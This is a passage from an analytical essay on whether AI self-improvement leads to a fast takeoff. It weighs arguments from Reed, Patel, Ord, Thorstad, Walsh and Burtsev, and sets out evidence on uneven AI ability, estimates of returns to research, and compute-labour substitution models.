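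Reed argues that simulation cannot fill the gap, for two reasons. First, a laboratory can't tell whether its simulation of an unfamiliar task is accurate. If it wanted a model that could win elections, it could only measure success on an election test it had made itself. The second reason, which comes from the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, is that information about what customers want does not exist until they choose between real products.

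Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but he expects it to come through slow and expensive contact with the economy, as companies either sell their models widely or recreate parts of the economy themselves. For example, an AI company might build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors.

The point about markets applies to fewer fields than Reed suggests. It fits his example of managing a large company quite well. But a drug for Alzheimer's disease, another of his examples, works or fails whatever customers want. To develop one, AI would need results from experiments, which a company could run without selling AI to millions of people. Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim that models become good only at what they practise. There is some evidence on transfer, or how far skill in one field carries over to another.

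### Patel's alternative

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that experience is the bottleneck, but thinks it could also lead to an explosion. In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of an AI do different jobs across the economy and learn from them. If the copies pool what they learn, one model could gain the experience of a whole workforce. This could happen even if AI never speeds up AI research.

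AI models still lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job after their main training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalls a dinner at which a biologist described judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel argued that human workers don't need a special training programme for each small task, and that laboratories prepare their slides differently.

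People disagree about the best way to supply this ability. The newsletter Interconnects argued that better handling of notes and documents would give models most of what Patel wants, without any new way of learning. Patel replied in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) with a story about saxophone students who each have one lesson and leave written notes for the next. However good the notes become, no student will play well at the first attempt. This is persuasive for physical skills but less so for office work, where written instructions often let a newcomer take over.

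Patel's explosion would be at the macro level, because the improvement comes from work throughout the economy, but a few companies might own the models. He has changed his emphasis on how far one company could pull ahead. In December 2025, he expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, and the millionth AI consultant to learn little that the others had missed. By August 2026, he expected the leader's advantage to grow, because the best model attracts the most users and so learns the most. He noted that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it only in June. Once models learn mainly from use, a model held back that long would miss four months of experience.

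The value of a lead depends on how quickly a model runs out of things to learn. If its error rate were inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of copies at work, a thousand copies would have a tenth of the error rate of one copy, and a million would have a hundredth. A company with ten times as many copies as its rival would make a little under half as many errors, so its lead would be valuable but not runaway.

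### Evidence that ability stays uneven

Researchers call an AI's mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jaggedness". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They express a model's score on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and cap extreme values, for example at 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those scores across tasks, so a model with the same score on every task has an index of 0.

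Their worked example compares two Google models on a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above average | 1.02 below average | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above average | 0.47 above average | 0.91 |

The older model was in the top 3% of human competitors at mathematics but the bottom 16% of people at the puzzles. One generation later, the gap had shrunk by about 40%. This supports the claim that ability is uneven, but not the claim that it must stay uneven. However, the comparison covers only two tasks, and a computer can check the answers to both, so the weaker skill may have improved through practice rather than transfer. The cap would also hide unevenness in very strong models. A model 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 30 above at the other would have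 an index of 0.

Programming offers a closer comparison, because the same work can pass an automatic check and still fail a human one. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI-testing organisation METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had once accepted. The maintainers did not know who had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

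Reed cites this as a sign that test scores can rise while real usefulness does not. But METR found that acceptance by maintainers improved too, perhaps 10 points a year more slowly than the scores did, and it regards even this difference as weak evidence. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the underlying test "flawed".

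Cognition, which makes a coding agent, has since tried to turn the maintainers' judgement into a test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers wrote detailed scoring rules for changes to their own projects, with a score of zero for any change that breaks an essential rule. In one task, a leading model printed every warning message correctly, but its code would have gone wrong if anyone later changed where warnings were sent. The best model in June 2026 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. On the tougher test described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the best score in October was 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

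FrontierCode supports both sides of the argument. Models still miss requirements that an experienced programmer would infer, even in their best field. But it also turned human judgement into something a computer could score, so the set of checkable fields can grow. The first version had 150 tasks, and each took a maintainer more than 40 hours, for a total of over 6,000. If every field needs that much expert labour, ability will spread at about the pace Reed expects.

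Biology shows the gap between knowing how to do something and doing it. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted basic laboratory tasks without human guidance.

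Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). Nine successes were too few for the trial to detect a moderate benefit, but other results suggest there was one. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

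The benefit was much clearer in tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. The contrast between the two studies supports Reed's distinction between describing a task and doing it. But the laboratory trial measured how well novices could use AI advice, not what an AI could do with its own instruments. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show what current models could contribute.

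### Evidence that ability spreads

The mathematical results of 2026 did not come from mathematical equivalents of AlphaZero. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) looks back on a January forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer, AI had proved dozens of theorems and the forecast looked doubtful. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that in November three researchers published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model on general sale.

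These are versions of the models that write software and answer everyday questions, whereas AlphaZero needed a new network for each board game. Superhuman skill in one field therefore no longer requires a machine built for that field. But Reed would expect success in mathematics, because software can check a proof line by line. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* also says that progress has been most visible where people can test ideas rigorously without physical experiments. The proofs show that general models can reach the top of a field where results can be checked, but they are little evidence of how the models would do in other fields.

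Forecasting is a harder case for Reed. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Ben Wilson, who published those results in December, put the gap in spring 2025 at 20 points.

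A forecaster may wait months to learn whether an answer was right, so no system can practise on live questions as AlphaZero practised chess. AI can evidently match the best people without fast feedback. However, developers can train a model on old questions whose answers are known, as long as they hide later news from it. Each question also has a definite answer and an exact score. Managers and negotiators have to change events as well as predict them, and people often cannot agree afterwards on whether a decision was good. Success at forecasting therefore widens the range of fields in which AI excels, but that range still does not include the ones Reed considers hardest.

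### Whether better learning would make practice cheap

Someone who expects a takeoff inside a sealed laboratory can accept that skill needs practice but argue that a better learner would need very little of it. Patel's example of robots makes this plausible. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control after very little training, so the hardware is already good enough for much useful work. The robots lack a program that learns as quickly as their operators do. If automated researchers invented one, their next model might leave the laboratory unskilled and learn a trade within days.

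Reed answers that researchers cannot tell which learning method is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. AlphaZero is partial evidence against this. DeepMind devised the method for Go, and it learned chess and shogi with almost the same settings, so a learning method can transfer even when the skill does not. But all three games have exact rules and unambiguous results. A laboratory could also invent unfamiliar games and programming languages and measure how fast a model learns them. Nobody knows whether the model that learned them fastest would also be quick to learn how to run a business.

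Patel has a different doubt. He finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability. But a researcher's lack of an ability is a weak reason to think it could not invent that ability, because designers often build machines that can do what the designers cannot. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess, which its creators could not have done. In 2026, models that still could not learn on the job solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

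Even a perfect learner would have to wait for results. The table uses rough, illustrative waiting times to show how long practice would take if each attempt depended on the result of the one before.

| Wait for each result | 100 rounds of practice | 10 rounds of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, for a software test | under 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 2 months, for a forecast | almost 17 years | 20 months |
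| 2 years, for a clinical trial | 200 years | 20 years |

A learning method that needs a tenth as many rounds of attempts finishes in a tenth of the time, but it would still take decades to learn a skill if each round's results took two years to arrive. Running many copies allows more attempts in each round but doesn't make the round shorter. Where old records exist, they can replace some rounds. A better learning method would let a takeoff spread quickly to any work whose results arrive within hours or days, including much work that no computer can check today, but it would help far less where results take years.

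### What would refute either side

Ordinary product releases are poor evidence, because companies improve their learning methods and collect new data from customers at the same time. In a clean test, a laboratory would let AI researchers improve a model for several generations with no new data from customers, experiments or hired experts. Outsiders would then choose fields that the laboratory had not prepared for and judge the model by real outcomes. Reed mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that the only informative test of running a restaurant may be to open one.

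If the model matched experienced professionals in those fields, or caught up with them after no more practice than a person needs, Reed's main claim would be false. If its scores on the laboratory's own tests kept rising for several generations while its results in the new fields stayed flat, those who expect automated research to bring general ability quickly would be wrong. One flat generation would not be enough to show this, since the next might discover the better learning method.

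To test Patel's version, a company could train two copies of the same model and give only one of them the lessons from millions of jobs. If that copy became no better at those jobs, experience would not drive a takeoff in the way Patel expects. If it improved only at jobs that some copy had already done, deployment would add separate skills one occupation at a time. If it also learned faster at jobs that no copy had tried, a broadly deployed intelligence explosion would become much more likely.

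## Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away

Each improvement in a self-improvement loop makes the system better at research but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, whatever fields the loop covers. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and dies away, as in Heylighen's repeated square roots, if the second is. If progress dies away, neither a laboratory nor a whole economy will have a singularity.

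### The growth equation

Many mathematical models of a takeoff use an equation of this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *a* · *A*^(1+*b*)

Here *A* is the ability of the self-improving system, which may be one program or a whole economy, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast that ability rises. The constant *a* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *b* measures the feedback. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of *a* · *A*^*b*. As the system becomes more able, this rate rises if *b* is above zero, stays the same if *b* is zero, and falls if *b* is below zero.

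Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, solves a version of this equation for an AI that designs its own successors. If *b* is above zero, ability reaches infinity at time

*T* = 1 / (*a* · *b* · *A*₀^*b*)

where *A*₀ is the ability at the start. If *b* is zero, ability grows exponentially and stays finite on every date. If *b* is below zero, ability keeps rising but more slowly than any exponential.

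Suppose *A*₀ is 1 and *a* is 0.5 per year. If *b* is 1, ability reaches infinity after 1/(0.5 × 1 × 1) = 2 years. The table compares this result with those for three other values of *b*.

| Years | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0 | *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 2.71 | 2.59 | 2.18 |
| 2 | infinity | 2.87 | 2.72 | 2.25 |
| 10 | | 1,024 | 148 | 12 |
| 20 | | infinity | 22,000 | 36 |

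When *b* is 0.1, ability reaches infinity after 20 years, but at the end of the first year it is only about 1% higher than under exponential growth. Nobody can measure AI ability that precisely, so we can't tell from early data which of the two curves AI is following.

Kendiukhov applies the model to processor speed, which doubled about every 18 months. If human brains start 100 times ahead, machines catch up in about ten years. They then take over the design work, *b* becomes 1, and the model reaches infinity about two years later. A human lead ten times as large would delay this by only five years. But processor speed is a poor measure of intelligence, and the model reaches infinity so suddenly only because it assumes that *b* jumps to 1.

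The equation also leaves out the intermediate kind of growth, which eventually outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity. It occurs, for example, if each tenfold gain in ability adds the same number of percentage points to the growth rate. Kendiukhov and Toby Ord both give this example, and Ord thinks it could occur if AI researchers benefited only weakly from having more colleagues.

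### The length of each cycle

AI developers improve their systems in rounds, because they have to design, train and test each successor before it can help with the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It may be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a new model, and decades for a new way of making chips.

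Ord shows that ability can grow to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the length of one cycle of self-improvement, falls towards zero. If every cycle takes at least a month, only a limited number can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so the total is finite however large the gains are. To reach infinity, the system must fit infinitely many cycles into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit.

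For example, suppose the first cycle takes 12 months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months, so if ability doubles in every cycle, it reaches infinity after two years. The last column shows what happens if no cycle can take less than one month.

| Cycle | Ability at the end | Finish with no minimum | Finish with a one-month minimum |
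|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 16 | 22.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 32 | 23.3 months | 23.5 months |
| 6 | 64 | 23.6 months | 24.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 24 months | 28.5 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 24 months | 38.5 months |

A minimum of one month per doubling of ability prevents the singularity, but the system still becomes a million times as able in a little over three years.

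A mathematical singularity can also take a long time to arrive. In another of Ord's examples, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 units of time and adds 1/*n* to ability. If the first cycle takes a year, ability reaches infinity after about a century. Whether a curve ever reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will improve in the next few years.

In practice, training time limits how short a cycle can be. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence by Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest that better algorithms could shorten training. If they made training 30 times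 as efficient, a company could make the next system ten times as large and still train it in a third of the time. Ord doubts that any such method could bring the length of a cycle close to zero.

Ord therefore thinks a takeoff in four phases is plausible. Ability first grows exponentially while people do the research. Growth then speeds up as machines shorten the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, it levels off near some limit. The middle phases could be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

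Rising growth rates would not prove that ability was heading for infinity either, although many economists' models would imply that it was. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would be finite on every date.

### Thorstad's case against a singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may reach human level, but denies that its intelligence will then keep accelerating until it is hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours. He thinks the claim that it will is unusual enough to need very strong evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad warns that fast growth often flattens out. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world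 population would reach infinity in 2026. There are now about eight billion people, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also finds the existing arguments for sustained growth too weak. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, since a fairly small difference in design ability seemed to separate inventing a computer from inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns will stay high. He adds that intelligence differs from design ability, because many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer. Both points are correct, so the case for a singularity needs evidence on how returns change over time.

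Thorstad expects falling returns mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. From 1971 to 2014, Moore's law continued only because the chip industry increased its research effort about 18-fold. AI researchers would be looking for the same ideas, so they would face the same problem.

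Eth and Davidson accept that ideas get harder to find but argue that the number of AI researchers could grow fast enough to compensate. They imagine one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress dies away. If the next two doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and even an endless series of such doublings would add up to only eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

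Economists express this as the returns to research, *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the simple model with AI researchers, *b* in the growth equation equals 1 − 1/*r*, so an *r* of 3 gives a *b* of about 0.67.

Measured this way, Moore's law counts against Thorstad. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 gives about 21 doublings. Research effort rose 18-fold, just over four doublings, so *r* was about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates of about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI. Ideas in chip design became much harder to find, but each doubling of research still produced several doublings of output. But this was not a closed loop, because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers.

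A loop with an *r* below 1 can still produce large gains before it slows. If software's first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as AI improves today with the help of more and better chips.

Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks, the parts of the work that can't speed up, limit the whole, as they did in Intel's partly automated chip design. Improving hardware also takes mines, factories and power stations, any of which could hold it back. Chan and colleagues answer that automation might remove the bottlenecks quickly enough. They cite a 2026 model in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research leads to explosive growth, but they also say nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation. If even one essential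 task does, Thorstad is right that there can be no singularity, although research might still become many times as fast.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, the energy they use makes them overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Everyone in this debate agrees that such limits must eventually slow progress, but they disagree about how far above human ability the ceiling lies. Eth and Davidson think it is probably far above. They argue that humans were simply the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and that because humans learn with far less computation than AI systems need, AI training should have plenty of room to improve. This is a good reason to think that better systems are possible, but only weak evidence that today's methods can produce them. Ord notes that neural networks might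 stop improving well below the level other designs could reach.

### Measuring gains in ability

Thorstad's last argument is that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in ability. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly.

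Ord's work provides a reply for chess and Go, where researchers measure performance with Elo ratings. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a player who gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one, but the choice does not affect whether ability reaches infinity on some date, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

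Other choices of scale can create a singularity that means little. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in every hundred jobs, then one in a thousand, and eventually none. The average number of jobs between mistakes goes to infinity, but the success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. An AI could pass through this "singularity" and still be unable to do any other kind of work.

Thorstad could accept all this and still reasonably ask for a scale on which AI has clearly improved exponentially and which also predicts how well it can do research. The most useful scale would measure how much additional research a better system can do, which Elo ratings and transistor counts don't measure.

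### Walsh's objections

The computer scientist Toby Walsh wrote in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but no runaway growth. His simplest argument, which borrows an idea from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess, so speed alone does not bring greater intelligence. This objection applies to many of the economic models, which track the number of AI researchers a company can run but not whether each one gets smarter. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. Its importance depends on how good the researchers are to begin with, since a million systems that can't do research would achieve no more than one such system.

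Walsh also argues that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning, and he considers this one of the strongest arguments. By 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people still made every improvement to deep learning itself. AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Chan and colleagues recount Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Walsh could still say that this does not guarantee better ways of learning.

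Walsh also warns that each gain may be half the previous one, which would keep a system's intelligence below a fixed ceiling, but he gives no evidence that AI research follows this pattern. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, offered one reason it might. He argued that the better we understand the mind, the more specialised knowledge we need for each further step, and he called this the "complexity brake".

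Walsh also argues that intelligence may have a natural ceiling, much as people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He points out that some problems are too hard even for exponentially faster computers, and that others have no general method of solution. But a machine could be far better than people at research without solving every problem.

Finally, Walsh sees no reason why runaway growth should begin at human-level intelligence. People are one point on a wide range that includes cockroaches and mice, and they may not be clever enough to build a machine that could start an explosion. He allows that the tipping point might be at some other level. This objection counts against Good's argument, but not against models based on *r*, in which the tipping point depends on returns to research and not on how machines compare with people.

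### Estimates of returns to AI research

The dispute with the sceptics therefore depends largely on whether *r* is above 1 for AI software. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated *r* from past human research by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast the research effort had grown. Across many kinds of algorithm, for example, the typical improvement was 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, though they put little trust in this figure.

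Eth and Davidson preferred an estimate for image recognition by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch estimated *r* at 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these figures left out new capabilities and improvements made after training, so Eth and Davidson raised their own estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and the AI researchers in their scenario would not.

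Davidson and Tom Houlden later estimated how large the acceleration might be. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of *r* for Epoch AI. They covered image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, and used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two fields extended well below 1.

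Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Dividing their growth rate for software, 1.1, by the combined growth rate of the two inputs, about 1.15, gives an *r* of about 0.96, very close to the threshold of 1. They point out serious problems with both methods. For instance, a count of papers about language misses some of the research behind language models, which use a technique called residual connections that came largely from work on image recognition. If computing power for experiments also stopped growing, a simple correction would cut all their estimates to about a third, putting them all below 1.

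Chan and colleagues use the estimates based on papers to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. They write *r* as λ/β, where λ measures how much faster research goes with more researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent *b* in the growth equation is λ − β. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so *b* is 0.39, and each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

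This calculation depends on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, *b* falls to 0.28 and the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. Acceleration would still be fast, but estimates with the same *r* can imply quite different dates.

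Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value of *r* could be higher or lower. Some past improvements worked well only on large computers, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from more computing power. But one brilliant AI researcher might achieve what a huge number of mediocre ones could not, which would make gains in ability more valuable than the estimates assume. The models have also been tested mainly on economies that grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill note that even an infinite number of excellent researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

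The estimates provide only part of the evidence Thorstad demands. They make it plausible that returns are high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, at least if computing power is not a serious constraint. They do not show that returns would stay high while AI became a thousand times as capable, which is the claim Thorstad rejects. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further analysis of old data. For example, a company could randomly give researchers different amounts of computing power and compare how much each group discovers.

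### A threshold for self-improvement

In September 2026, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences proposed a way to measure whether a self-improvement loop is gaining strength. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

- *a* is the amount by which a small gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if none of the benefit were lost. It is not the *a* in the growth equation.
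- χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next AI system. It falls if, for example, people are too busy to review what AI produces.
- σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder as ability rises.

If *R* is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, while if *R* is below 1, the effect fades. When there is no delay and none of the benefit is lost, *R* is essentially the same as the economists' *r*, with *a* corresponding to λ and σ to β. METR (2026) describes a set of models by nine economists, who independently found a closely related threshold.

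The main advantage of Burtsev's version is that *R* can change as AI improves. In one scenario, ability is 0 today and 1 at the limit of present methods. At the start, *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, so *R* is 0.75. When ability reaches 0.2, χ has risen to 0.88 because less of the benefit is lost, and *R* is 1.06. By 0.5, almost none of the benefit is lost, but progress has become so much harder that *R* has fallen to 0.74. The loop therefore strengthens and then weakens. A new method could raise the limit and start another period of strengthening.

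Burtsev also simulates stronger and weaker feedback. In these simulations, AI reaches human level at an ability of 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, reaching human level takes 24 years, a figure based loosely on expert surveys.

| Strength of feedback, *a* | Highest value of *R* | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
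| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ. But they show that feedback too weak to cross the threshold can still save many years. They also show that crossing the threshold and reaching human-level AI are separate events. In the third row, *R* rises above 1 and falls below it again before AI reaches human level.

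In this model, more money and researchers speed up progress without necessarily changing *R*, so fast progress doesn't prove that a loop sustains itself. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress at first. Cycle length matters too, as it does for Ord. If *R* is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a small advantage can double at most once every six months, however much a company spends.

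*R* can also differ between a laboratory and the wider research community. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 when working alone, and each also gains 0.5 from every unit of progress at the other. An equal improvement at both then leads to 1.2 times as much in the next cycle, so together they are above the threshold, although neither could sustain the process alone. In Burtsev's simulations, a group of laboratories that share freely goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for laboratories that share little, even though the first group puts 20% less effort into research. If the real numbers were like these, self-improvement would speed up at the macro level but die away at the micro level, and laboratories could halt it by no longer sharing. One laboratory could take off alone only if automated research raised its own *R* above 1.

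## Whether AI research can speed up without the rest of the economy

A takeoff in one laboratory requires what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. The paper models how a shortage of people, computing power or data could break this feedback loop. It also models an economic loop, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for more chips and data. A takeoff that depends on the economic loop is a macro-level takeoff.

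### Three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three loops, each containing the one before. The software loop runs on existing chips. The chip-technology loop adds the design of better chips and of the equipment to make them. The full industrial loop adds the building of chip factories, power stations and whatever else those need. The waiting times in the table are rough figures for today's industry.

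| Loop | Smallest unit that contains it | Wait for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One laboratory with its existing data centres | Days to several months |
| Chip technology | Laboratories and the chip industry | One or two years for a new design, often far longer for a new way of making chips |
| Full industrial chain | Most of the industrial economy | Three years or more for a new chip factory |

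If the software loop takes four months and a new chip takes two years, the loop runs six times before the first better chip arrives. If software improved as quickly as Forethought thinks possible, a takeoff might be over before the two larger loops contributed anything. AI could shorten the longer waits too, since people spend much of that time on design and construction, but some of the delay is physical. A silicon wafer spends about three months in a leading factory, no matter how quickly the chip was designed.

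No laboratory contains the second loop today. Google comes closest, because it designs its own AI chips, but other companies manufacture them.

How far the software loop can go on a fixed stock of chips depends on what AI researchers use the chips for. They need chips to run on and, as Chan and colleagues point out, for experiments. A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time.

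### Trading researchers for experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1% and output stays the same. If researchers' pay doubled relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much computing power per researcher to do the same research. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would use only about 1.4 times as much, because computing power could replace fewer of its researchers.

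The standard formula for combining two inputs, when both are equally important at the start, is

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *K* is computing power for research, *L* is research labour, and *F* is the combined research effort. All three start at 1. Suppose a laboratory automates its research, which raises *L* to 10 while *K* stays at 1.

- If substitution is hard and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and *F* = 1/(½ + ½ × 0.1) = 1.8.
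- If substitution is easy and σ is 2, then ρ is ½, and *F* = (½ + ½ × 3.16)² = 4.3.

With ten times as many researchers, the two cases differ by less than a factor of three. The gap becomes enormous as the loop continues and the number of researchers grows.

| Elasticity, σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
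| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

When the elasticity σ is 0.5, research effort can at most double, even with unlimited researchers. There is a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but not when it is 1 or more.

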